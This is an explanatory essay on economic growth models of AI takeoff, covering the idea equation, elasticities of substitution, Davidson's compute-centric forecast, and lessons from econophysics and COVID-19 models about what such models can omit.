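# What quantitative models of AI takeoff and explosive growth may leave out

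## How the models turn computing power into growth

The American economy has grown by roughly 2% a year per person for about 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones thinks it distinctly possible that artificial intelligence (AI) will end that trend. Other economists and AI forecasters have built mathematical models in which AI takes over research and production, the extra research makes AI better, and growth climbs to 30% a year or more. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines "explosive growth" as world output rising in a year to at least 30% above its previous peak, which excludes recoveries from a crash. At 30% a year, world output would double in under three years, compared with more than twenty at today's rate of about 3%.

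Critics reply that the models omit something decisive, such as tasks that AI cannot do, or the years that firms need to adopt a new technology. In a debate from spring 2023, *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu both assumed that AI would one day do most human work. On that assumption, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold for a decade, while Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Clancy accepted the models' logic but doubted that they hold so far outside the experience they describe, because a simplification that is harmless at 2% growth may not be harmless at 20%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in the wider profession, with experts disagreeing mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve.

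### Ideas, labour and machines

Growth models usually have three inputs: capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour and ideas. Ideas are unusual because any number of people can use the same one at once. Every programmer can write in Python, for example, while an office only has room for so many firms.

Suppose a country doubles its workers and its capital. It can run a second copy of every factory, so output doubles even if nobody learns anything new. The larger population also contains twice as many researchers, and everybody can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it would make growth speed up indefinitely if every input could grow along with output.

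Today, a richer economy builds more machines but does not produce more people. Trammell and Korinek (2023) centre their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, on this difference between capital and labour, the scarcer of which limits growth. Before about 1900, better technology fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and on one common reading of the (unreliable) historical data, growth accelerated over many centuries. Then birth rates fell as incomes rose, and higher output no longer led to a larger population. Economists describe the present situation with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research produces ideas but ideas become harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. Growth in such a model depends on the number of researchers and ultimately on the number of people. This may also explain why electricity and computers did not change the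 growth trend, because neither could replace human workers in all kinds of work.

AI that could completely substitute for human workers would turn labour into an input that grows through investment. A company short of workers would buy more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and price the hardware for that much computing at about $15,000. If AI software used its hardware as efficiently as the brain, and each AI matched the average American worker, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. This growth would come from AI workers building more AI workers, and would not require new ideas. However, the calculation assumes that AI can completely substitute for human labour, and much of the dispute is about whether it will.

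Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production raises growth dramatically in nearly all the models they consider. The effects of automating research alone are less certain and depend on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### The idea equation

Most models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond, describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for whole economies:

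dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and R is research effort by people or machines. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes A to be algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles if a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research runs in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles progress when λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The other parameter, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^β, so when β is above zero, a fixed research effort yields smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises.

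Setting λ and β to 1 makes the equation simple enough to work by hand, because A drops out of the right-hand side and leaves dA/dt = R. How fast A rises then depends only on research effort. Let A start at 1.

| Years elapsed | A if R stays at 1 | A if R equals A | A if R equals A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |

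With constant effort, A grows linearly, by one unit a year, so its percentage growth slows from 100% in the first year to 50% in the second. If effort equals A, A grows exponentially, at the same percentage rate for ever. If effort equals A squared, the solution is A = 1/(1−t). Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and A passes every finite number before the end of the first year.

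Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual reasoning for why research effort would rise with the level of technology. Once AI does the research, the quantity of research labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them. More efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. With a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, which is the exponential case in the table. If better AI also earned enough money for the stock of chips to grow in proportion to A, R would be proportional to A squared.

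For other values of λ and β, the same substitution gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Progress speeds up on a fixed stock of chips when λ is larger than β, so that λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An acceleration driven by better algorithms alone is called a software intelligence explosion.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of only about 0.32 for the return to research in the whole American economy, which is far too low for ideas alone to make growth accelerate. They show that it may still be enough once machines can do all the work. Output then buys machines as well as research, and growth accelerates if the return to research and the exponent on capital add up to more than 1. The exponent on capital would therefore have to be above 0.68, which means that doubling every machine in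 the economy would need to raise output by a little over 60%. The standard assumption is that it would raise output by 100%.

Substituting chips times efficiency for researchers treats a large number of poor researchers as equal to a few good ones. If that were right, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and few people who have worked in a laboratory would accept that.

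### Elasticity, and how one task can hold back another

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In the idea equation, λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort. If λ is 0.5, 1% more effort speeds up progress by about 0.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to test whether feedback loops can produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, from algorithms to AI capability and back to the discovery of new algorithms, and add up the products. If the total is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, and the acceleration sustains itself. If the total is below 1, the loops still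 help, but their effect dies away.

The elasticity of substitution is a different quantity. It measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Imagine a laboratory whose progress depends equally on two tasks, writing code and running experiments, and suppose that AI makes code a hundred times more abundant while the supply of experiments does not change. A common formula for such cases is

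output = (½ · code^ρ + ½ · experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). If the two tasks are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), output rises about fiftyfold. At an elasticity of 1 it rises tenfold. At an elasticity of two-thirds (ρ = −0.5) it rises only 3.3-fold, and even an infinite supply of code could never raise it more than fourfold. At an elasticity of zero, the extra code is worth nothing.

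When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce task limits total output, and economists call it a weak link. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat this as the natural case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the paper that much of this literature builds on. Part of their reasoning is that if the elasticity in the research sector were above 1, human researchers would not be a necessary input, and accumulating ordinary machines would already be enough for explosive growth.

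Choosing the formula and choosing two-thirds as the elasticity are separate decisions. The first sets the functional form, the shape of the equation that links inputs to outputs. The second is calibration, which means picking parameter values from data or expert judgment. Critics of the AI models have attacked both decisions.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson combined these parts into a forecast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most later takeoff models use an approach that began with this report. Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could finish within a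 year if they made it a priority. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

The model is compute-centric, meaning that what AI can do depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten operations in 2020. The model treats all software progress this way, as equivalent to more computing power.

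Davidson next estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to perform every cognitive task than to perform 20% of them. The best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of similar size might be enough to close the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. The correlation between brain size and IQ in humans, which Davidson admits to extrapolating "heroically", suggests about two.

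AI can cross that gap through more efficient software, more computing per dollar, and more spending. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of these three factors, so their growth rates add.

- **Investment.** Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, Davidson supposes that companies and governments "wake up" to its value. The fraction of the world's chips in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.
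- **Hardware.** Davidson fits a semi-endogenous growth model to the history of chip research and finds a return to research of about 5. Each doubling of cumulative spending has brought five doublings in computing per dollar.
- **Software.** The same method gives a return of about 1.25, from data that Davidson calls shaky.

With human effort alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. In a fuller simulation with additional bottlenecks, it takes twelve years.

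The program then includes the effects of AI. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, uses that to determine the share of tasks AI can now perform, and adds AI labour to software research, chip research and the general economy. Better software and chips make the next training run larger, and higher output pays for a further increase. These feedback loops cut the twelve years to about five.

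They are so powerful because training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it. A summary of the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an example. Suppose that 20,000 researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Suppose also that by the time AI can do the research itself, a doubling is a hundred times harder and takes four million researcher-years. A company that had just spent four months training such an AI could use a tenth of the same computing to run it, which on Davidson's assumptions would support 100 million copies. The first doubling would take about a month. The example assumes that 100 million researchers can work side by side without getting in each other's way, which means that λ is close to 1.

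Davidson's model includes weak links. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is two-thirds, as in the laboratory example above. If AI automates half of all tasks, people move to the other half and output doubles. An unlimited supply of AI labour can then raise output by at most another factor of four. Some tasks also need machines, or computing for experiments, however much AI labour is available. Davidson estimates that with unlimited AI labour but no new machinery, output would rise about sixfold and progress in chip research about a hundredfold, but calls these values a "wild guess".

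To reflect that uncertainty, Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing the parameters at random between cautious and aggressive values each time. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. One run in ten finished in under 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the five years of the best-guess run partly because Davidson discarded draws in which AI would already have been automating a noticeable share of the economy, which removed many of the widest gaps. When Davidson assumed that full automation would need less computing power, the median fell to 1.7 years.

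Ten years before full automation, world output in the simulation's median case doubles every 21 years, about as fast as it does now. Two years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, which is already explosive growth, and one year before, every 0.7 years. Davidson warns that these rates are probably too high, since the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to use. Davidson notes that the model also omits the data that AI needs for training, the time that displaced workers take to move to new tasks, and the incentives of investors, whose spending follows a path that Davidson sets by hand. Critics now raise several of these omissions, which Davidson had already tried to account for by adjusting the results by eye. The adjustment left the median at three years but moved the slowest tenth of outcomes from 12.5 years or more to 20 or more.

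Later models changed particular parts of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment a decision within the model and adds adjustment costs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition under which the loops overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it delivers per chip. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the history of automation to measure how much weak links slow growth.

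### Faster AI, faster growth and endless acceleration

Davidson's three-year figure refers to what AI could do, but it is easily misread as an economic forecast. Faster AI progress, faster output growth, and a growth rate that rises without end are separate outcomes, and any of the models may produce one without the others.

AI can improve quickly while economic output barely responds. One reason is slow deployment, which leads Davidson to expect AI's impact to take off more slowly than its capabilities, unless superhuman AI removes the delays itself. Another reason, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that the loop that speeds up AI research only requires AI to be good at AI research. AI might improve quickly at work where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, and much more slowly at the messier jobs that make up most of the economy. In their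 equations, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on AI's ability to do those jobs.

Output can also grow very fast without accelerating. If an economy is run entirely by machines, each machine produces half a machine's worth of output a year, and the owners reinvest 60% of it, then the stock of machines grows at a constant 30% a year, ignoring wear and tear. This growth is explosive even though its rate never rises. Trammell and Korinek describe a less extreme version in which land is fixed and earns 5% of income. The fixed supply of land prevents endless acceleration, but full automation still raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold. Proving that growth cannot accelerate forever therefore does not prove that it will stay below 30%.

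Growth can also accelerate without being explosive in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense. A growth rate that rises from 2% to 2.1% and then to 2.2% could keep rising without limit, but it would take a very long time to become explosive by their definition. Some authors nevertheless use "explosive" for any growth rate that keeps rising.

Aghion and colleagues divide endless acceleration into two types. In the first, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. Full automation of ordinary production leads to this if technology also keeps improving at a steady pace. In the second, output becomes infinite at a definite date, as A does in the last column of the table above. Full automation of research can lead to this. Ord shows that the common equation, in which dA/dt is proportional to A raised to some power, allows only the second type, because any faster-than-exponential growth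 it produces reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt instead equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, A still outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. No data yet exist that could distinguish the two equations at the levels of capability in question.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Physicists generally treat an infinity in a model as a sign of where the model stops working. Ord recommends doing the same here, since some part of the system that the modeler left out has to take over before the date when the equation reaches infinity.

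## What physicists' models of economies and epidemics left out

Physicists have calculated a date for such an infinity before. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted a curve whose growth rate rises with its level to estimates of world population and economic output since the year 0. The curve reaches infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They cite a population analysis from forty years earlier that gave 2026. Like Ord, they expected an abrupt change in how the world grows rather than a literal infinity.

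Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970 and then slowed. Johansen and Sornette attributed the slowdown to friction and similar effects, which round off a curve as it nears the point where it would become infinite. A demographer would have pointed to falling birth rates. Demographers usually break their projections down by age, region and stage of development, but Johansen and Sornette deliberately used world totals, arguing that totals often predict better when many small parts interact.

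In the AI models, chips replace people, and an economy can make more chips as it grows richer, so falling birth rates no longer matter. The models may still leave out something else that specialists would have expected, as physicists' models of economies and early models of COVID-19 did.

### Four complaints about econophysics

Johansen and Sornette's paper belongs to econophysics, a field in which physicists apply statistical physics to markets and economies. Gallegati, Keen and colleagues were economists who sympathised with the field, and in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006) they credited it with real discoveries in finance and industrial economics, where data are plentiful. But they thought that physicists did not know the economic literature, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal laws throughout the economy, and used unsuitable theoretical models.

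Lux, one of the four critics, gives an example of the first problem in *Applications of Statistical Physics in Finance and Economics* (2008). In 2000, physicists published three similar models in which inequality emerges from random exchanges between people, and the popular science press welcomed them enthusiastically. The sociologist John Angle had published essentially the same model in 1986. The physicists' ignorance of earlier work made their models somewhat less original, but it did not make their results wrong.

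Weak statistics did more damage. Some physicists claimed that share prices oscillate faster and faster before a crash, which would make its date predictable. Their equation had seven free parameters, so it could fit many different price histories, and an outsider who tried to reproduce some of the published fits could not do it from the information available. In 2002, two proponents forecast that the American stock market would decline and then drop sharply in the first half of 2004, and they made similar forecasts for other countries. Lux shows that the curve for the German index matched prices well up to early 2003, but its later predictions were virtually uncorrelated with what happened. Lux thinks this failure also casts doubt on the 2052 forecast, which used the same method.

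Econophysicists' belief in universal laws is understandable, according to Shalizi's *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), because many of them had studied phase transitions, such as the change from liquid to solid. Near certain transitions, very different materials behave alike, and a crude model can give the right numbers for a real substance. People trained on such problems learn that details rarely matter. That lesson sometimes holds in finance. Large price changes, for example, follow a similar statistical pattern in practically every market that researchers have examined. Gallegati and colleagues accepted that finding, which rests on enormous amounts of data, but objected to expecting the same regularity where data are sparse.

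### An economy in which nobody makes anything

They were most concerned about the theoretical models. *Statistical mechanics of money* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2000) describes the simplest kind. Everybody in a simulated economy starts with the same amount of money. The computer picks two people at random, makes one the winner, and moves some money from the loser to the winner. If the loser cannot pay, the computer moves on to another pair. After many rounds, the amounts settle into the same exponential distribution that physicists find for the energies of molecules in a gas. Only 37% of people then have more than the average.

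In this model, whatever one person gains in a transaction, the other loses, so total wealth never changes. This is a good assumption for a gas, in which collisions conserve energy, but in an economy it means that people can become more unequal but never richer on average. No choice of parameter values would make the economy grow, because the equations have no term for production.

Quevedo and Quimbay (2019), in *Piketty's second fundamental law of capitalism as an emergent property*, added the missing term. In their version, people produce goods before they trade and save a fraction s of what they produce. The combined wealth of two trading partners then changes by

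change in wealth = s(1−h)/(h−s) · combined wealth

where h measures how strongly people hold on to what they have, and is always larger than s. If s is zero, the change is zero and the old exchange model returns. If h is 0.8 and s is 0.4, two people who start with 2 units between them finish with 2.4. In a simulation with 1,000 people, total production grew exponentially, as it does in the standard growth model named after the economist Robert Solow.

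How much the omission matters depends on what the model is for. In the review *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007), Yakovenko replies that the critics were asking a different question, because the model only describes how money spreads among people. Farmers can grow more coffee beans, but "nobody can grow money on a money tree". In 2000, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had warned that material wealth is not conserved and may follow a different distribution. They also added firms that borrow capital, hire workers and sell a product, and the distribution of money stayed exponential.

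That is reasonable evidence that production can be left out of a model of how money is distributed. It does not extend to wealth, because Quevedo and Quimbay found that inequality of wealth rose with the saving rate. It also does not help explain growth. *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) offers another defence, that exchange models already contain production if everybody is assumed to produce and consume at the same rate. But production that exactly matches consumption leaves nothing to accumulate, so the economy still cannot grow.

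### The replies, and the verdict ten years later

The physicist Joseph McCauley accepts much of the criticism in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*. He calls the conservation of money "a silly assumption" for a modern economy, in which banks create and destroy money through credit, and he sees no reason to expect universal laws of social behaviour. However, he lists seven research centres that had never assumed money was conserved. He also rejects the proposal that physicists learn from economists. He thinks economists' standard models of production have no better empirical support than their models of exchange, so physicists should test what the textbooks teach or ignore it.

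The two physicists contradict each other on credit. Yakovenko points out that a loan creates a debt equal to the new money, so the total stays the same if debts count as negative money. Economists' usual measures leave out the debts, so by those measures banks do create money. We therefore need to know what a model's measure of money includes before we can say that the model omits credit.

Shalizi, who had left physics for statistics, found the four complaints fair but too mild. Shalizi also criticised mainstream economics, whose models assume a kind of rational decision-maker that experiments have shown not to exist. So an economist may be right about what a physicist's model lacks and still use a model with serious gaps.

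Ormerod, another of the original critics, returned to the subject in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016). Ormerod found that econophysics had added to scientific knowledge but still had little influence on economists or policy makers. Physicists' poor knowledge of economics and weak statistics remained obstacles. Many physicists also seemed to believe that good science would win recognition even if they didn't consider what policy makers need.

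One model borrowed from physics did succeed. Researchers adapted a model of turbulent fluids to describe how violently prices fluctuate, treating the fluctuations as the product of many components, some of which change quickly and others slowly. In forecasts of exchange rates, the adapted model did better than several standard economic ones. Lux attributes this success to the researchers' rigour in testing their forecasts by the standards of economic statistics, rather than simply copying the physics.

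### An epidemic in which nobody reacts

Epidemic models also have a feedback loop that can produce explosive growth, because each infection can cause more infections. The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If it is above 1, the epidemic grows, much as AI progress accelerates when the elasticities in Cunningham and colleagues' test add up to more than 1.

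Suppose that the reproduction number is 3 and that people keep meeting each other at the same rate throughout. The epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of people are immune, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other. By that time so many people are infectious that the virus goes on to reach many more. The share of people z who eventually catch it satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−3z)

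which gives z = 0.94, or 94% of the population.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, changed one assumption. In their model, people avoid each other more when deaths rise and less when deaths fall. They divide the rate of new infections by

1 + (D/D₀)^k

where D is the number of deaths per day, D₀ is the number at which people cut transmission by half, and k measures how sharply they react. Take a population of 10 million in which 1% of infected people die, D₀ is 50 and k is 1. To stop the epidemic from growing while hardly anybody is immune, people have to cut transmission to a third of its normal level. They do so when the divisor equals 3, which happens at 100 deaths a day.

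Deaths then stay close to that level, because people become more careful when deaths rise and relax when they fall. A hundred deaths a day correspond to 10,000 infections a day, so after a hundred days the virus has reached only about a tenth of the population. The standard model would have produced a tall peak followed by a rapid decline.

How much people's caution reduces the total number of infections depends on how long they remember deaths. If they react only to current deaths, the virus starts spreading again whenever they relax. The epidemic then lasts much longer, but without a vaccine it still continues until infection has made at least two-thirds of people immune. Weitz and colleagues also let people react to the total number of deaths so far. That number never falls, so the caution never wears off, and the epidemic can end while most people remain uninfected.

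Leaving this out led to forecasting errors. A forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) strongly influenced American policy in 2020. Its early versions departed from conventional epidemic modelling and assumed that daily deaths would rise and fall symmetrically. If the peak was two weeks away, daily deaths would return to their current level in four weeks and keep falling fast. In many states, they instead fell slowly or plateaued.

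Conventional models could also leave out behaviour. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London used a standard epidemic model in which contact fell because governments closed schools and imposed lockdowns, but not because people heard about deaths and became careful on their own. They still correctly predicted that a second wave could follow when governments lifted the restrictions, and in some places one did.

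Weitz and colleagues came from departments of biology, physics and industrial engineering, as well as an institute for infectious disease research. Their model reproduced the plateaus but failed a second test. They expected people to move around least when deaths were highest, but Google's data from 17 states showed that in most of them, movement had begun to rise before deaths peaked. The team could reproduce this pattern after adding fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks to the model. However, a model with more adjustable terms fits more patterns, and they offered the result only as a proof of concept.

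### Four questions for any alleged omission

These cases suggest four questions to ask when a critic says that an AI model has left something out:

1. Which term of the model would it change?
2. Does it alter whether growth accelerates, how fast it accelerates, or only when the acceleration shows in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output?
3. Has anybody measured its size?
4. Does the model already include it under another name?

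The objection that exchange models left out production became useful when Quevedo and Quimbay added production to the equations, because anybody could then calculate what difference it made. The general objection that the real economy is more complicated applies to every model and changes no forecast. In the AI models, a task that nobody can automate affects the result through the elasticity of substitution. A shortage of chips for experiments reduces research effort, R, or the progress that a given effort produces. Slow adoption by firms does not appear in the idea equation, because it affects what happens after AI has improved.

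Obstacles to explosive growth that are similar in size can have very different effects. In the fastest case from the earlier table, dA/dt = A² and technology reaches infinity after one year. If an obstacle halves the speed of research at every level of technology, the equation becomes dA/dt = ½A² and technology reaches infinity after two years. If the obstacle instead lowers the exponent from 2 to 1, technology grows exponentially, at a constant growth rate. If firms take ten years to adopt each advance, technology follows its original path and GDP responds ten years later, unless AI companies need the lost revenue to pay for their research.

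A real mechanism can also be too weak to matter. Weitz and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 deaths a day for D₀, which sets how strongly people react to deaths. While few people are immune, the height of the plateau is proportional to D₀, so knowing that people react is little help in predicting how many will die until somebody measures how strongly they react. The results of the AI models likewise depend on several parameters that nobody has measured, including the ones that Davidson calls a "wild guess".

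The last question helps avoid counting an obstacle twice. The exponent λ in the idea equation already accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so a critic who makes a further deduction for duplication has to show that λ is too high. Similarly, an estimate of the return to research from historical data already includes the effects of whatever slowed research in those years, such as failed experiments and regulation, but only at their past strength. Waiting a month for an experiment may have barely slowed human researchers who needed that month to plan the next one, but it may greatly slow research once AI can plan the next one in an hour.

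### How far the comparison goes

None of these critics was writing about AI, and the comparison fits some parts of the AI literature much better than others. The complaint that outsiders ignore economics does not fit Jones, Aghion or Korinek, who are economists. It is more plausible against forecasters outside the profession, such as Davidson, who wrote for a grant-maker, or Besiroglu, an AI researcher, though both took their main equations from economists and discuss the economic objections at length. The epidemic models also show that an author's training is a poor guide to what the equations leave out.

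The AI models also allow a wider range of growth outcomes than the exchange models. An exchange model without production gives zero growth for every choice of parameters, while the idea equation can give slowing, steady or accelerating growth, depending on λ and β. Many disputes about the idea equation are therefore about parameter values, although critics of AI forecasts also object to its functional form.

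The complaint about statistics is the one that best applies to models of AI takeoff. Econophysics did well with millions of price changes and badly where data were scarce. Epidemic forecasters could compare their curves with the number of deaths a few weeks later, but nobody has any data on a completed AI takeoff. Davidson's estimate of the gap between partial and full automation is based on very little evidence.

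Exchange models and the early COVID-19 forecasts are well known partly because they went wrong. Critics rarely write about models whose omissions turned out to be harmless. These cases show how an omission can ruin a forecast, but we can't infer from them how often that happens. A long list of things missing from the AI models is therefore weak evidence against them until somebody has worked out how each one would change the results.

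## Unautomated tasks as a limit on growth

Economists who doubt that AI will make growth explosive usually point to the tasks that machines still cannot do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to this objection. The argument has four steps:

1. Making almost anything takes many different tasks.
2. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.
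3. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they do, while people improve slowly at the tasks that remain.
4. What machines make becomes cheap, so spending shifts to the tasks that people do, and the economy ends up growing only about as fast as people get better at them.

Jones illustrates the first two steps with the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, shops and customer service. A brilliant design is worth little if the factory produces faulty phones.

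The economist William Baumol described the last two steps in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four musicians about as long to play today as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods.

Suppose an economy produces only cars and concerts, people always want them in equal numbers, and half of the workers make each at first. Productivity rises by 4% a year in the car industry and stays constant in concert halls. Output initially grows by 2% a year. But the car industry needs fewer and fewer workers, and the rest become musicians. After 55 years, nine workers in ten are musicians and output grows by only 0.4% a year, although productivity in the car industry still rises by 4% a year.

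In this example, the slow task always stays with people. Aghion, Jones and Jones built a growth model in which machines take over such tasks at an assumed pace but don't get better at the tasks they already do. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Liu added improving machines and found that two effects on machines' share of income can cancel out. Automating more tasks raises the share, while improving existing machines lowers it because their output becomes cheap. Growth can then stay steady for a long time even though automation never stops. Jones and Tonetti, who recount this history, used data on American industries to measure how fast automation has advanced and how much it has added to growth.

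### What unlimited software would be worth

An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. As Jones points out, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

We can calculate how much an unlimited supply of one task would add to output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula from the laboratory example takes a simple form:

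1/output = a/X + b/Z

Here X is the amount of the task that machines are about to take over, Z is the amount of everything else, and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, the share of income that X earns, s, equals its share of the right-hand side. If X becomes unlimited, a/X falls to zero. The right-hand side shrinks to 1−s of its old value, so output rises by the factor

1/(1−s)

Similarly, if you spend half of a trip driving and half waiting at a border, an infinitely fast car would only halve the total time.

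Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so Jones concludes that infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. If the tasks that could be done in infinite quantity earned 50% of income, output would double, and if they earned 90%, it would rise tenfold.

For other elasticities σ (sigma), the factor is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). The results depend heavily on the elasticity:

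| Share of today's income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

Davidson's compute-centric model uses an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, while Jones and Tonetti have used several lower values. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives a 19% gain in output from automating half of the economy's inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. At Davidson's value, the same automation would quadruple output.

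The formula also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that takes over all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income and a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a gain of 50%. But if the people who used to do that work moved to physical tasks and did them equally well, the labour available for those tasks would double, and so would output. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same move would raise the gain from just under 20% to almost 50%. Unlike this simpler formula, Jones and Tonetti's simulations allow people to move between tasks.

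### Why the limit loosens late

At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles each time the share of the economy that still depends on people halves. Automating the first 50% therefore raises output by the same proportion as going from 98% to 99%.

Suppose that every year AI takes over tasks worth one percentage point of today's income and makes their output unlimited. This adds 1% to total output in the first year and 2% after 50 years. When ten points are left, it adds 11%. Growth passes 30% only when four points are left, so a constant pace of automation produces 96 years of slower growth followed by four years of explosive growth. Somebody who only looked at GDP would have little warning.

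So it matters a great deal whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the ultimate weak link. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight would hold back the economy. That would rule out infinite output, but not necessarily explosive growth. If the 1% is a share of today's income, the table still allows output to grow a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.5, which is about 36% a year over 15 years. At an elasticity of 0.2, growth over the same period would be only about 8% a year.

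### Measuring automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate how much faster machines improve than people. They used official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with shorter or separate series for farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. They wanted to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from adding workers and machines.

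In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same. The firm saves nothing at first but gains later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They suggest, for example, that a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950.

Official data do not include the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and judge how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, machines performed a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

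Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each task gets more labour. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect raises labour productivity by 1.7% divided by 0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Labour productivity rose by 2.3% a year in the data, so people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity together contributed about −0.1% a year.

Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, and machines earned about 35% of income. Machines must therefore have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, since 35% of 3.6 is roughly 1.3, and subtracting 0.1 gives 1.2. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry studied and 9.5 points in the computer industry. These estimates are lower bounds if firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour.

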